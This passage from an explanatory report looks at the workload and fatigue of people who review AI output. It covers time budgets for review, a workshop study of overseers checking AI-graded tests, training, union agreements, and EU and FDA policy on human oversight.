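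Review also takes a predictable amount of time. If a handler checks 60 settlements a day at three minutes each, the employer has to set aside three hours a day. The employer may prefer to assume that people will fit the checks in somewhere, but then the handler has to do them during breaks or in the evening.

More time may not be enough if people spend it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with a background in computer science or psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests in four workshops. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to misjudge.

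That works only if people can predict where the AI will go wrong, and Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that task length doesn't predict this well. Faas and colleagues also recommend giving overseers a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. They based these recommendations on the workshops and theories of job design, and have not tested whether following them reduces fatigue over months of work.

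### Training, workload and collective agreements

In BCG's "brain fry" survey, people whose managers answered questions about AI reported less fatigue, and people whose employers expected more work because of AI reported more, though these are only associations. The scribe studies are another reason to consider training. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes on notes, compared with an average of 16, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. Training might bring others closer to 27 minutes, unless scribes simply suit the heavy users best.

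Training costs employers relatively little. Promising not to raise targets costs more, because the employer gives up part of the gain it hoped for. Hospitals may still make that promise because doctors are hard to replace, but call centres may not. Sean O'Brady, whose research covers call-centre unions, told Isaacs that companies invest "just enough to make it work".

Where employers won't make such promises voluntarily, unions can bargain for them. O'Brady describes agreements that give call-centre workers a right to another position in the company if they lose their own. His team also studied workplaces in Germany and Italy where managers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals. He says managers there often agree with the rule because it reduces the costs of unhealthy work.

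Employers may still resist because they lose a way to identify weak performers. O'Brady argues that they save on staff turnover and absence, though he gives no figures, and that unions warn them about faulty technology. He also says the approach works best where the law gives workers strong rights and unions are well organised, so it may not transfer easily to an American software company with no union.

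### Law and official guidance

Employers in the European Union have a general duty to assess risks to workers' health, which in principle covers mental strain from supervising AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, mainly to protect the people affected by the AI's decisions. It sets no limit on how many agents or approvals one person may handle.

The two aims overlap, however. Faas and colleagues cite an account of effective oversight in which overseers must not be too fatigued to control their own actions. On that account, an employer that exhausts its overseers also fails the people they are supposed to protect.

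Gong and colleagues propose that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration consider measuring users' mental workload before approving AI medical devices. If adopted, the proposal would make manufacturers pay for some of the testing, and hospitals would learn how demanding a product is before buying it.
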